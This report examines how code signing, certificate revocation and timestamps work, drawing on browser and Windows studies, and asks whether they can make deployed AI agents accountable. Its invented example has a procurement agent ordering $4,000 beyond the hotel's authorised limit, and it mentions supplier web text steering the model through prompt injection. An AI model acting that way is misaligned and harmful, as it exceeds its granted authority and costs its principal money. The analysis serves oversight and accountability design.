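# Can code signing and revocation make deployed AI agents accountable?

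## How signing and revocation work, and what makes an agent accountable

Code signing attaches a publisher's name to a piece of software, so that anyone who receives a copy can check who released it and whether anyone has altered it since. In revocation, the organisation that issued a certificate vouching for the publisher declares it invalid before it expires. Microsoft and Apple build both into their operating systems, and web browsers use a similar system to check websites. The question is whether signing and revocation can also make AI agents accountable. An agent here is a deployed system in which an AI model, given instructions and tools, takes actions with limited human supervision, such as placing an order rather than just explaining how to place one.

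Microsoft announced Authenticode, its code-signing system for Windows programs, in June 1996, as part of a technology for downloading programs from web pages. According to O'Reilly's *Microsoft's Authenticode Technology*, the aim was to make publishers accountable for the programs they wrote. Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Signing* claims without qualification that "digital signatures ensure accountability".

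Code signing and revocation can make deployed AI agents only partly accountable. A signature can establish which publisher released the agent's software and that nobody has changed the signed code. Revocation can end trust in that publisher's certificate, but only if the party relying on the certificate checks whether it has been revoked. Neither shows what the agent did on a particular occasion, with whose permission, or who should be liable for the result.

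### From a file to a name

A publisher first runs the finished program through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. Changing even one byte of the file changes the hash. The publisher's signing tool then combines the hash with a private key, which only the publisher should hold, to produce the digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't use that key to make one. Publishers sign the hash instead of the whole file because public-key arithmetic is slow on long files.

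A public key doesn't identify its owner, so a publisher needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to the named publisher. A certificate authority (CA) issues the certificate after checking the publisher's identity and confirming that the key is theirs. Each certificate is valid between two dates. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), the rulebook for CAs that issue publicly trusted code-signing certificates, limit that period to 460 days for certificates issued since 1 March 2026. They also require publishers to keep the private key in dedicated hardware.

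A customer's computer can trust a CA it has never dealt with by following a chain of certificates. A second CA has signed the first one's certificate, a third may have signed the second's, and the chain ends at a root key that the maker of the operating system installed in advance. Chains are needed because software starts out with only a limited number of CA keys that it can take as given, according to *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard for certificates.

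The program then reaches the customer's operating system, which is the relying party, the general term for whoever decides whether to trust a signature or credential. The operating system hashes the program again, uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature against the new hash, follows the chain to a root it already holds, and checks the dates and revocation status. If every step succeeds, the signature is valid.

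A valid signature proves that a particular key signed particular bytes. Authenticode signatures cover a file's executable code but not the complete file, so that publishers can add more signatures and timestamps later. If the certificate authority did its checks properly, the certificate also ties the key to a real publisher. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, a code-signing certificate does not identify a particular piece of software, so a company may use one certificate to sign all its software.

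Microsoft (2013) told its customers that a valid signature "does not guarantee that the software is safe to run". A signature also doesn't show that the named party meant to sign. According to *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a signature identifies who controlled the code when it was signed. That may not be the developer who wrote it, since a separate team or company often holds the keys. The bulletin lists five threats to a signing system: theft of the private key, unauthorised certificates, misplaced trust in a certificate or key, signatures on malicious code, and weak cryptography. In all five, the relying party's check can still succeed. Microsoft's *Managing the Digital Signature or Code Signing Keys* explains that a stolen key can make malicious code appear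 to come from a legitimate publisher.

Certificates can carry a flag called "non-repudiation", which Cooper's standard defines as marking a key for use against a signer who *falsely* denies an action. Verifying a signature can't show whether a denial is false, because a thief may have used the key without the publisher's knowledge, so somebody has to investigate. Recent editions of the underlying certificate standard call the flag "content commitment" instead.

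### Taking trust back

Certificates can become invalid before they expire for ordinary reasons. Cooper's examples are a name change, an employee's departure, and the known or suspected theft of a private key. An authorised person then asks the CA to revoke the certificate. The CA/Browser Forum also provides for a "certificate problem report", a complaint of suspected key theft, fraud or misuse. Since April 2024 it has set stricter requirements for revocation when a publisher's certificate has been used to sign suspect code. Whether it acts on a request or a report, the CA records the revocation and must then inform every relying party.

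A certificate revocation list (CRL), one of two standard ways to publish revocations, is a signed and dated list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. The certificate authority (CA) reissues it on a schedule, say hourly or weekly. Relying parties download the list and check it for the serial number of the certificate they are verifying. A revocation reported just after a weekly list is issued may not reach them until the next list, a week later.

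The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the list with a live query about one certificate. A server run by the CA, or by someone it has authorised, returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) explains that "good" means, at a minimum, that no current certificate with that serial number is revoked, but not necessarily that the CA ever issued one. Servers may also prepare their answers ahead of time, so an answer may predate a recent revocation.

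The protocol has the relying party suspend acceptance of a credential until it gets a response, but the server may be down or may return an error such as "tryLater", and the protocol leaves error messages unsigned. A relying party that accepts a credential when it can't obtain the revocation status fails open, or soft-fails. One that refuses the credential fails closed, or hard-fails. Browsers mostly fail open, because otherwise an outage at one CA would block working websites. If a payment system fails closed, an outage halts every agent's purchases, but if it fails open, it can go on honouring a credential that the owner cancelled an hour ago. Santesson and colleagues give high-value funds transfers as an example of where timely status matters, and an agent with a company's purchasing account is a similar case.

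People run software for years, but if signatures expired with their certificates, every program's signature would become invalid within 460 days. Publishers avoid this with a timestamp, a third party's signed record that a signature existed at a given time. The IETF's *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (2001), the internet standard for requesting timestamps, describes how they let people checking a signature continue to accept it if it was made before the certificate was revoked. Pinkas, in *Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities*, requires the timestamp to predate both the certificate's expiry and its revocation date.

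The second condition depends heavily on the revocation date the CA enters. Suppose a certificate is valid from 1 March 2026 to 1 March 2027. The publisher signs and timestamps a program on 10 May. A thief copies the key on 1 June and signs and timestamps malware on 5 June, and the publisher notices on 20 June. If the CA enters 1 June as the revocation date, the May program's signature stays valid and the malware's does not. If it enters 20 June, the malware's signature stays valid too.

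Revocation only changes what a relying party will accept the next time it checks, so a process that is already running continues if nobody checks it again. This limit matters more for agents than for ordinary programs.

### The parts of a deployed agent

A signed program is a file that stays as its publisher left it, whereas an agent combines parts that often come from different organisations and change on different schedules. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describe agents as systems capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision". The rest of this section follows an invented example, a hotel that uses an agent to buy furniture, starting with the agent's parts.

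The agent's *model* is a large language model, which here runs on the model company's servers. Its *instructions* include a standing text about its role and limits (the system prompt), the hotel's request for chairs, and in practice whatever the agent reads while working. Its *tools* are the functions it can call, such as searching a catalogue or placing an order. A server called a tool gateway may decide whether each call goes through. The agent's *credentials* include an access token, which it presents with each request to show what it is allowed to do. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. The *operator* is the procurement firm that deploys and runs the agent. The *principal* is the hotel, on whose behalf the agent acts. Each *instance* is one running copy of the agent, with its own task and context, and the procurement firm may have dozens on a busy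 morning.

A software vendor sold the procurement firm the program that connects all these parts, and the vendor's signature on that program is the only one in the example so far.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) sorts an agent's identity into four layers, each with its own kind of evidence. A hash of the weights, the numbers that training produces, can identify the model, and a hash of the system prompt can identify the configuration. A short-lived certificate can identify the running process, and an access token can carry the authority a person or company has delegated. A model stays the same until someone retrains it, while a configuration may last for one task. A vendor's signature on release day therefore can't cover settings that the operator writes the following month. Signing the model also has limits, which a later section covers.

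Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do. Even with a complete set of credentials, an agent's behavior can vary because language models are nondeterministic, meaning that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input. An investigator who holds the exact signed copy of an ordinary program can usually reproduce a bug by running the program again, but an agent that bought the wrong chairs may buy the right ones on the second run.

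Current practice falls short of even this. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. South (2025) describes the effect on logs in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. A call that an agent makes for a user often looks just like one the user made. South wants to replace this impersonation with delegation, in which the token would identify both the person who granted the authority and the agent that used it.

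### What accountability requires

Writers disagree about what accountability means, and how well signing provides it depends largely on the definition. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, by Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, gives a narrow definition from computer science, in which a protocol provides accountability if it can identify every party whose departure from the rules causes a security violation. Signing does rather well by this definition because the purpose of signatures is to identify parties.

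Bovens asks for much more in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court or an auditor, and it need not be the party that the actor works for. Bovens argues that reporting and debate are not enough by themselves. A sanction must be possible, even if nobody imposes it, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He also rejects transparency as a substitute, since publishing information does not necessarily bring scrutiny from any specific forum. Publishing a list of signed agents would not guarantee that scrutiny either.

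Bovens's actors are people and organisations. An agent can generate an explanation on request, but it has no money or position to lose, and Otsuka and colleagues note that it has no legal personhood. The procurement firm, the hotel or one of their suppliers will have to answer for the chairs.

In *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2011) define accountability by its consequences and don't require a forum. In their working definition, an entity is accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever it violates the policy, there is a non-zero probability that it is, or could be, punished. Punishment means that the violator ends up worse off, in an expected or typical sense, than if it had not committed the violation. They model a system as a sequence of events, assign each participant a utility for the outcome, and compare the violator's utility with and without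 the violation. If the procurement firm overspends and then loses money in an unrelated flood, the loss is not punishment because the overspending didn't lead to it.

A firm can be accountable under the working definition and still profit from breaking the rules. Suppose the procurement firm earns a 10% commission, so that $4,000 of excess orders brings it $400, and the hotel catches one overspend in ten and charges a $3,000 penalty. The firm is accountable because each violation carries a chance of punishment and the penalty far exceeds the commission. Yet the expected penalty is only $300, so overspending earns the firm $100 on average. Feigenbaum and colleagues discuss how their notion differs from what economists call incentive compatibility, where following the rules is also the profitable course. The difference could be especially important for agents, because they can repeat a small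 violation thousands of times.

They also argue that punishment can work without anyone identifying the violator, which is a reason not to make signatures central. Their example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who overstates what an item is worth to them risks winning it at a loss, and nobody needs to know who did it or even that it happened. The hotel could do something similar by taking a deposit from which the payment system automatically deducts any overspend. I.D. checks would then add little, at least until a loss exceeded the deposit or the two sides disagreed about the limit.

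Authenticode's designers did think about consequences. Microsoft and VeriSign, then a leading certificate authority, made publishers take a binding pledge not to sign programs containing viruses or other harmful code, and Microsoft's proposed criteria for companies included a check of their financial standing. The deterrent came from a contract with a solvent company, which the signature identified.

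### Six tests

Booth and colleagues published their concept paper on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. It consists largely of questions for a possible NIST project on applying existing identity standards to agents inside companies, and it excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. The questions make a good checklist because they break the problem into things that someone could build. Together with work by Bovens and by Feigenbaum and colleagues, they are the basis for six tests selected for this report.

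| Test | What an investigator asks | Nearest questions from Booth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Who acted? | How can a company identify an agent, and what counts as strong authentication? |
| Configuration | What was running? | Which metadata does an agent's identity need, and should it be fixed or vary by task? |
| Authority | What was permitted? | How does an agent prove its authority for a specific action, or act "on behalf of" someone? |
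| Record | What can be proved later? | How can logs be tamper-proof, and how can actions be tied back to a human authorisation? |
| Withdrawal | Can it be stopped? | How should companies issue, update and revoke an agent's keys? |
| Consequence | Who bears the cost? | None |

The last row is empty because NIST asked about technology, not about who bears the consequences. The test stays in the table because Bovens and Feigenbaum et al., who agree on little else, both treat possible consequences as essential to accountability.

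Withdrawal fits Bovens's concept of accountability least well, because he regards accountability as retrospective and switching off an agent mostly prevents future mistakes. However, he counts a forum's power to block an actor's decisions among the possible consequences. A judgement against the procurement firm would also be a poor remedy if the agent kept buying chairs during the hearing.

### The $4,000 overspend

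The hotel authorised $10,000. The supplier invoiced $14,000 for two $7,000 orders placed forty minutes apart. The vendor's signature on the agent program is valid.

To attribute the orders, the investigator has to tie each one to a credential and an instance, and rule out that it came from a hotel employee on the same account or a stranger with a copied token. The vendor's signature identifies the vendor, but it doesn't show who ran the program or distinguish one instance from another. Two instances may be the whole explanation here, since if each placed one order, neither went over $10,000.

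The signature helps most with configuration. It shows that the signed program code is the vendor's unaltered release, so the investigator can set aside the theory that somebody tampered with it. But it doesn't cover anything the vendor didn't sign. The signature would still verify if someone at the procurement firm had typed 15,000 where the hotel wrote 10,000, so the investigator needs the model version, system prompt and tool settings as they stood at the time of each order. The signature would also verify if text on a supplier's web page had steered the model, an attack known as prompt injection.

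To determine what the agent was authorized to do, the investigator needs the terms of the hotel's grant and the limits in the token. The $10,000 ceiling may have appeared only in the model's instructions, while the token allowed orders of any size. If so, the agent disobeyed the hotel, but the ordering system let through only what the token allowed, and the procurement firm should explain how it set up the token. The signature on the program doesn't help settle this question. A signed token would help, but its signature covers a grant of permission rather than code.

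The record has to be reliable even when someone has an interest in changing it. The procurement firm keeps the agent's logs and is also the party most likely to owe money. Timestamps from an outside authority would show that the log entries existed before the dispute began. If each instance signed its orders with its own key, the investigator could match orders to instances. The program's signature dates from its release, so it can't show what happened on the day of the orders.

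The procurement firm needs to withdraw the agent's access quickly, since a third order may be on its way. It can cancel the access token, which works if the ordering system checks whether the token is still valid, and it can shut down the instances. South argues that if someone may have compromised an agent, the company should also delete the agent's identity and make sure the deletion reaches every connected system. Revoking the vendor's code-signing certificate would be the wrong response, because it could cut off every customer the vendor has while the two running instances kept their tokens.

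The supplier might take back some of the chairs, which would reduce the $4,000 loss. Otherwise, the hotel, the procurement firm and the vendor would have to rely on their contracts to settle who is liable, because Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. The signature identifies only one company for the hotel to contact, and that company may well have done nothing wrong. Even the old Authenticode pledge probably wouldn't help, because it bound publishers not to distribute code that they knew, or should have known, would harm a user's computer, and the hotel's computers weren't harmed.

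## Web browsers: revocation checks that fail open

Cancelling an agent's credential works only if the relying party checks for cancellations. Researchers have measured how well these checks work on the web, where the relying party is a browser and the credential is a website's certificate, which ties the site's public key to its domain name. Someone who steals a site's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, unless the certificate authority (CA) revokes the certificate and the browser detects the revocation. For much of the past fifteen years, many browsers did not detect revocations.

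### Why browser makers stopped insisting on an answer

Adam Langley, an engineer who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explained the difficulty in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. To check live whether a certificate has been revoked, a browser has to reach the CA's server, and often it can't. For example, the login page of an airport's wireless network may use an encrypted connection, so the browser has a certificate to check, but the network blocks all other traffic, including the query to the CA, until the traveller signs in. If the browser failed closed, the traveller could never sign in. An outage at the CA would cause the same problem.

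Even a successful check makes the user wait for the page. Langley put the median query time at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second. The CA also learns the user's internet address and which site they are visiting. Most of these queries travel unencrypted, as Mozilla's *CRLite* points out, so anyone on the network path can read them as well.

Browser makers therefore let the connection go ahead when a query failed. Langley argued that this made the check useless against a real attacker. To exploit a stolen website key, an attacker has to get between the user and the real site, and from there can usually block the query to the CA too, so the browser accepts the certificate. He compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". He wrote that revocation can work against attackers who sit close to the website's server and can't block the user's query, but that position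 also lets them obtain new certificates for the site from other CAs and switch between them.

Google turned off live checks for most certificates in Chrome. Revocation checking came up again in April 2014 with Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that could expose websites' private keys. In ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Langley told users that switching the checks on would not make them more secure.

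*Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, from the software company GRC, disputed this. It conceded that a well-placed attacker can defeat a check that fails open, but pointed out that many attackers are not well placed. That is true, but it means the protection is weakest against the most capable attackers.

Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) argued in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* that browsers should fail closed. A browser that can't get an answer can't know whether the certificate is good, so it should refuse the page and let the user see that something is wrong. Website owners would then have a reason to complain to CAs with unreliable servers. They also doubted that an outage had to be so damaging, since browsers can store earlier answers and CAs can spread copies across many servers, as large websites already do. But they understood that no browser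 maker wanted to go first, because a browser that correctly refuses a page looks broken to users when another browser loads it.

### Ten thousand checks a day

Suppose a client stores no earlier answers and makes 10,000 revocation checks a day, evenly spread, against a CA server that is available 99.9% of the time. On an average day, 10 checks get no answer. A client that fails closed refuses those 10 connections, nearly all of them to sites with nothing wrong, while one that fails open allows them all.

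| In one day | Fail open | Fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| Server available 99.9% of the time | 10 accepted unchecked | 10 refused |
| Attacker blocks the server all day | 10,000 accepted unchecked | 10,000 refused |

Failing open looks like a good trade-off under the conditions in the first row. If one certificate in a hundred is revoked, the client meets 100 revoked certificates a day, catches nearly all of them, and lets one through about every ten days. Failing closed is also more disruptive than 10 refusals spread across each day would be, because outages cluster. A server that is available 99.9% of the time can be down for almost nine hours a year, and if those hours are consecutive, the client refuses about 3,650 connections in a row.

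An attacker changes the comparison, because a thief with one stolen key needs to block only the client's query about the stolen certificate. If the client fails open, the chance that it accepts the certificate rises from 0.1% to 100%. If it fails closed, the thief can't use the certificate, but anyone who can block the server can stop the client's work. A company might sensibly let an agent read a catalogue without a completed check, but not pay an invoice.

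### What the 2015 and 2018 studies found

Liu and colleagues studied all the parties to a revocation: website owners, CAs and browsers. To study the owners, they collected about five million certificates that had been valid at some point, using 74 scans of the whole internet made between October 2013 and March 2015. They then checked these certificates against the CAs' revocation lists, which they downloaded daily for six months. More than 8% of unexpired certificates had been revoked, mostly because of Heartbleed, though the share was above 1% even before it. Fewer than 1% of the certificates that websites were still using were revoked, so an ordinary user would have met a revoked certificate much less often than the 8% suggests.

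They also found that the revocation lists were hard for browsers to use because of their size. The list covering a typical certificate was 51 kilobytes, and the largest, from Apple, was 76 megabytes. A phone would have had to download such a list before loading the page.

The researchers tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. They installed a root certificate they had created on each machine and set up 244 websites with different combinations of revoked certificates and unreachable servers. No browser in its default settings checked every certificate and refused the connection when it couldn't get an answer. Internet Explorer 11 came closest. Firefox queried the CA about a site's own certificate but accepted the certificate if the query failed. None of the mobile browsers, on iPhones, Android or Windows phones, checked for revocation. The Android browsers asked websites for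 their certificates' revocation status but ignored responses showing that a certificate had been revoked.

A technique called stapling addresses the delay and the privacy problem that arise when a browser asks the certificate authority (CA) about a certificate's status. The website fetches a signed, dated status answer from its CA in advance and attaches ("staples") it to its certificate when a user connects, so the browser doesn't need to contact the CA and the CA doesn't learn who visited. Stapling alone still fails open, because an attacker with a stolen key can leave the answer out and the browser will connect anyway. A later addition, Must-Staple, closes this gap with a flag in the certificate that requires the browser to refuse any connection without a fresh answer.

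*Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, a 2018 study by Chung, Lok and colleagues, tested whether everyone involved could make that work. The researchers queried 536 CA servers every hour for about four months from six locations on five continents. An average of 1.7% of requests failed, which would mean 170 failed checks a day for the client in the example. More than a third of the servers (36.8%) had at least one outage. A two-hour failure at the CA Comodo left about 163,000 of the million most popular domains without status answers in some regions.

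Chung and colleagues thought Must-Staple could work despite the outages, since a typical status answer stayed valid for a week and a website could keep using its stored copy. Browsers and web server software were the bigger obstacles. Only Firefox enforced the flag, and not on iPhones. Nginx, a popular web server program, sent no status answer to the first visitor, so a browser that enforced the flag would refuse the connection. Apache, another web server program, discarded a stored answer that was still valid if it ran into an error while fetching the next one. Only 0.02% of certificates carried the flag, and the researchers concluded that the web was not ready for Must-Staple.

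The web never became ready for the OCSP Must-Staple flag. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority that had issued 97% of the flagged certificates in the 2018 study, announced in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* that from 7 May 2025 it would reject all requests for certificates with the flag.

### Lists inside the browser

The 2015 and 2018 results are dated, because browser makers and CAs have largely moved away from live OCSP queries. DeBlasio (2026) notes in *Change to Chrome's CT policy* that the CA/Browser Forum has made OCSP support optional for CAs. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that most browsers that still make live queries still fail open.

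Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only as lists. At its busiest that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason for the shutdown, because even a CA that chose not to record who visited which site could do so by accident or be compelled to by a government. The service also took considerable resources to run each year.

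To use revocation lists without making users wait, browser makers collect the CAs' lists, shrink them, and send the result to every copy of the browser as a background update. When a user visits a site, the browser looks up the certificate on the user's own computer, so login pages and CA outages no longer interfere with the check and the CA learns nothing about the visit. An attacker can still block the updates, but Langley noted in 2012 that they would have to do so continuously from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one query during the attack.

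The important difference between browsers is how much of the list they send. Google capped Chrome's list at 250 kilobytes in its early years and left out most revocations, reasoning that the great majority were administrative. Liu and colleagues found only 0.35% of revoked certificates on it. Google's reasoning worked poorly even for important sites, since only 41 of the 392 revoked certificates belonging to the 1,000 most popular domains ever appeared on Chrome's list. Ten years later Mozilla put Chrome's coverage at about 1%, or 35,000 revocations out of four million.

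Since version 137, released in 2025, every desktop copy of Firefox has downloaded a compressed record of all revoked certificates that appear in transparency logs, which are public, append-only records of issued certificates. The record updates every 12 hours and uses about 300 kilobytes a day, compared with 300 megabytes for the original lists. Mozilla argues that leaving out the "unimportant" revocations isn't safe, because about half of all revocations have no stated reason and some owners may not want to disclose a security problem. After the change, Mozilla also planned to stop making live queries for ordinary website certificates. This is the best answer so far to the problem Langley described, and it undercuts the old claim that revocation can't work on the web. But most people don't use Firefox. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from APNIC, the organisation that allocates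 internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, puts Chrome's market share at 80%.

There is still a delay between one published revocation list and the next. A Let's Encrypt list that APNIC examined was issued on 22 April 2026 and valid until 1 May, nine days later, which APNIC considered slow by the standards of computing.

Agents don't necessarily benefit from any of this. An agent that shops through Firefox gets Firefox's list, but one that calls a supplier's server directly from its own program has no such list unless its developers provide one. Let's Encrypt first announced the end of its live service in *Intent to End OCSP Service*. It expected no effect on websites or their visitors but warned that some non-browser software might have trouble. Google's CA postponed its OCSP shutdown to 1 May 2026 because some users needed more time to stop relying on it, according to Google's *October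 2025* (2025) notice.

### Certificates that expire sooner

Langley's *Revocation doesn't work* (ImperialViolet, 2011) had proposed the simpler solution of issuing certificates that last only a few days. In a passage that APNIC quotes, he wrote, "If you want to 'revoke' a certificate, just stop renewing it."

The industry is slowly moving to shorter certificate lifetimes. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cut the maximum for website certificates from 398 days to 200 for those issued from 15 March 2026, with further cuts to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour, as did 25 of the 30 CAs that took part. The other five abstained. Let's Encrypt already issues most of its certificates for 90 days and will go down to 45 by February 2028. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, any subscriber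 can also choose certificates that last six days.

The ballot's sponsors wrote that status services "do not adequately protect relying parties". Browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably, however, because they need only the certificate and a clock. This check contacts no server, so an attacker cannot block it, and browsers can fail closed on expiry without locking users out whenever a CA has an outage. If a thief steals a key at a random point in a certificate's life, the certificate has on average 199 days left under the old maximum lifetime, about 24 under the 2029 maximum, and three if its full lifetime is six days.

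Three days is still a long time for an attacker. APNIC doubts that cutting certificate lifetimes from 90 days to 45 achieves much, because attackers now do their damage in minutes or hours. Expiry also doesn't stop a thief whose theft goes unnoticed. If the site renews its certificate without changing its key, the stolen key will work with the new certificate too. A thief who has taken over a site can also use that control to get a certificate with a new key, and the real owner then has to find that certificate and get it revoked.

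Short certificate lifetimes suit websites because a site presents its certificate at each new connection. They help much less with signed software, because a timestamp keeps a program's signature valid after the certificate expires. An agent's access token is more like a website's certificate in this respect, and a later section covers how long tokens should last.

Expiry also makes the CA's decision easier to carry out, because the CA only has to decline to renew. Revocation means switching off a certificate that somebody is using, and in 2024 a DigiCert customer went to court to stop a revocation.

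### DigiCert's 83,267 certificates

Before DigiCert, a large American CA, issues a website certificate, it checks that the customer controls the domain. One method is to have the customer add a random string to the domain's public records. In one version of this check, the string has to start with an underscore so that it can't match a real domain name. DigiCert (2024) found that its system had sometimes left out the underscore since a redesign that began in 2019, affecting about 0.4% of the relevant checks. The chance that a string would match a real domain name was practically negligible, but the CA/Browser Forum's rules require a CA to revoke a certificate within 24 hours when its domain check is unreliable, with no exception for harmless faults.

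DigiCert's incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker (Rowley, 2024) gives the timeline in UTC. At 22:36 on 29 July, DigiCert warned customers that it would revoke their certificates within 24 hours. At 11:33 the next morning, it learned that Alegeus, a customer that provides financial technology for healthcare, was seeking a temporary restraining order, a short-term court order that can be granted before the other side has been heard. The court granted the order at 19:01, barring DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. Less than an hour later, DigiCert gave all its customers up to 120 hours. It finished revoking the 83,267 website certificates on 3 August, five days after the warning.

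The delay had other causes, which may have mattered more than the court order. DigiCert had spent much of 30 July talking to browser makers and customers about the effect on critical infrastructure, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned in *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) that websites and services might go down. Most customers couldn't replace their certificates in a day because they still did it by hand, and some mistook the warning email for phishing. Google's Chrome team said it had no authority to grant exceptions and left the decision to DigiCert, but later agreed that customers had faced real difficulties.

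A business that depends on an agent could make nearly all of Alegeus's arguments. CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), slides from a meeting in Tokyo, sets them out. Alegeus argued that revocation would cut people off from their healthcare accounts and expose the company to penalties and lawsuits. It said that DigiCert had caused the problem and would suffer no harm from waiting, and that a seven-day delay was minor. It also claimed that DigiCert had broken its contract by supplying improperly checked certificates. The slides answer that the Forum's rules make customers accept immediate revocation when the rules require it, and that the court hadn't seen all the contract documents. They also quote a warning that, if such orders spread, customers could use them "en masse" to get around security controls.

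CAs also face pressure from browsers to revoke on time. About a month before the lawsuit, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting another CA, Entrust, after it repeatedly failed to comply with the rules. Many of these failures were late revocations, as Matt Palmer noted in *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024). Without Chrome's trust, a CA's certificates lose most of their value to customers. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, because a forum can question the CA in public and penalize it, but it applies to the company that issues the credentials. An agent's operator would be in Alegeus's position, with every reason to ask for more time.

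DigiCert's case alone doesn't show that customers would fight a revocation in a genuine emergency. The missing underscore had put almost nobody at risk, so Alegeus had a fair argument that revocation would do more harm than the error itself. Heartbleed is a better test, because private keys might have leaked. A month after Heartbleed became public, only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked their certificates had done so, according to earlier research that Liu and colleagues cite.

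## Windows software: stolen keys, false identities and late revocation

On Windows, a timestamp keeps a program's signature valid after the certificate expires, whether the program is legitimate or malware. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Broken Shield* that a certificate authority (CA) therefore has to revoke a misused code-signing certificate even if it has expired, and keep the revocation available indefinitely, because somebody may run the signed file many years later. For website certificates, a CA can usually stop reporting a revocation once the certificate expires.

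### Choosing the revocation date

Signatures timestamped before a revocation's effective date stay valid, so the CA also has to choose that date carefully. The choice is harder when the publisher keeps signing legitimate files after its key was stolen.

Suppose a publisher has a certificate that is valid from 1 January to 31 December. The publisher signs version 1 of its program on 15 February. A thief copies the key on 1 March and signs malware with it on 10 March. The publisher, unaware of the theft, signs version 2 on 20 March. It then discovers the theft, and the CA revokes the certificate with an effective date of 1 April. All three files have timestamps.

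| File | Signed on | Revocation dated 1 April | Dated 1 March | Dated 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 15 February | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| Malware | 10 March | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Version 2 | 20 March | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

The April date leaves the malware's signature valid. If the CA backdates the revocation to 1 March, Windows rejects both the malware and version 2. Customers who install version 2 then get the "unknown publisher" warning that Windows shows for unsigned software, until the publisher signs version 2 again with a new certificate and sends out new copies.

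Kim and colleagues call the January option a hard revocation, because it invalidates everything ever signed with the certificate. Choosing a later date is a soft revocation, which keeps some legitimate files valid but requires the CA to know when the misuse began. Usually the CA knows only the signing date of the earliest malicious file found so far. If it chose 10 March on that basis, malware that the thief had signed on 4 March but no antivirus company had yet seen would stay valid.

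An agent vendor would face the same choice. If it signed weekly updates with one certificate, a hard revocation near the end of the certificate's 460-day maximum lifetime would invalidate about 65 releases, including those that customers were running.

The timestamps don't show which of the two March files is the malware, since the same key signed both. To tell them apart, the publisher needs its own record of what it signed. Kim and colleagues proposed a public log in which CAs would enter every code-signing certificate and publishers would enter the hash of every file they sign for release. A publisher could then search the log for files it didn't recognise, and the earliest of them would help date the theft. A thief could evade this check by not logging the malware, so Windows would have to reject unlogged files.

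### Stuxnet and the 2018 study

The best-known early case of signed malware is Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Its makers signed parts of it with keys stolen from legitimate companies. In 2018, Kim and colleagues published the first study of the whole revocation process for Windows software, from discovering a misused certificate to notifying users' computers that it has been revoked. They collected 145,582 code-signing certificates.

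The researchers first had to estimate how many certificates were in use for signing malware. Website certificates can be found by scanning the internet, but a code-signing certificate is found only when someone finds a file signed with it. The researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate wildlife populations. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones appear in a second catch. If the catches contain *n₁* and *n₂* animals, with *p* animals in both, the estimated population is *n₁n₂/p*. With catches of 100 and 80 and an overlap of 20, the estimate is 400, although the ecologists have seen only 160 different animals.

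The two "catches" were the certificates seen by the security company Symantec and those seen by VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines. Kim and colleagues estimated that in any given week of spring and summer 2017, between 1,004 and 1,786 certificates used to sign malware had not been revoked. On average, this was 2.74 times the number the two sources had seen. The true figure was probably higher, because security companies share samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

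Discovery didn't lead to quick revocation either. The industry's rules at the time gave a CA seven days to revoke a certificate after learning that it had signed malware, unless the owner had a good reason for delay. Kim and colleagues measured the time from the first detection of a malicious file to the appearance of its certificate on a revocation list. The median was 38 days, but a minority of very slow cases raised the average to 171.4. The slowest took 1,553 days, more than four years. Some of this delay was not the CAs' fault, since an antivirus company may detect a file without telling the CA. However, the calculation leaves out certificates that CAs never revoked.

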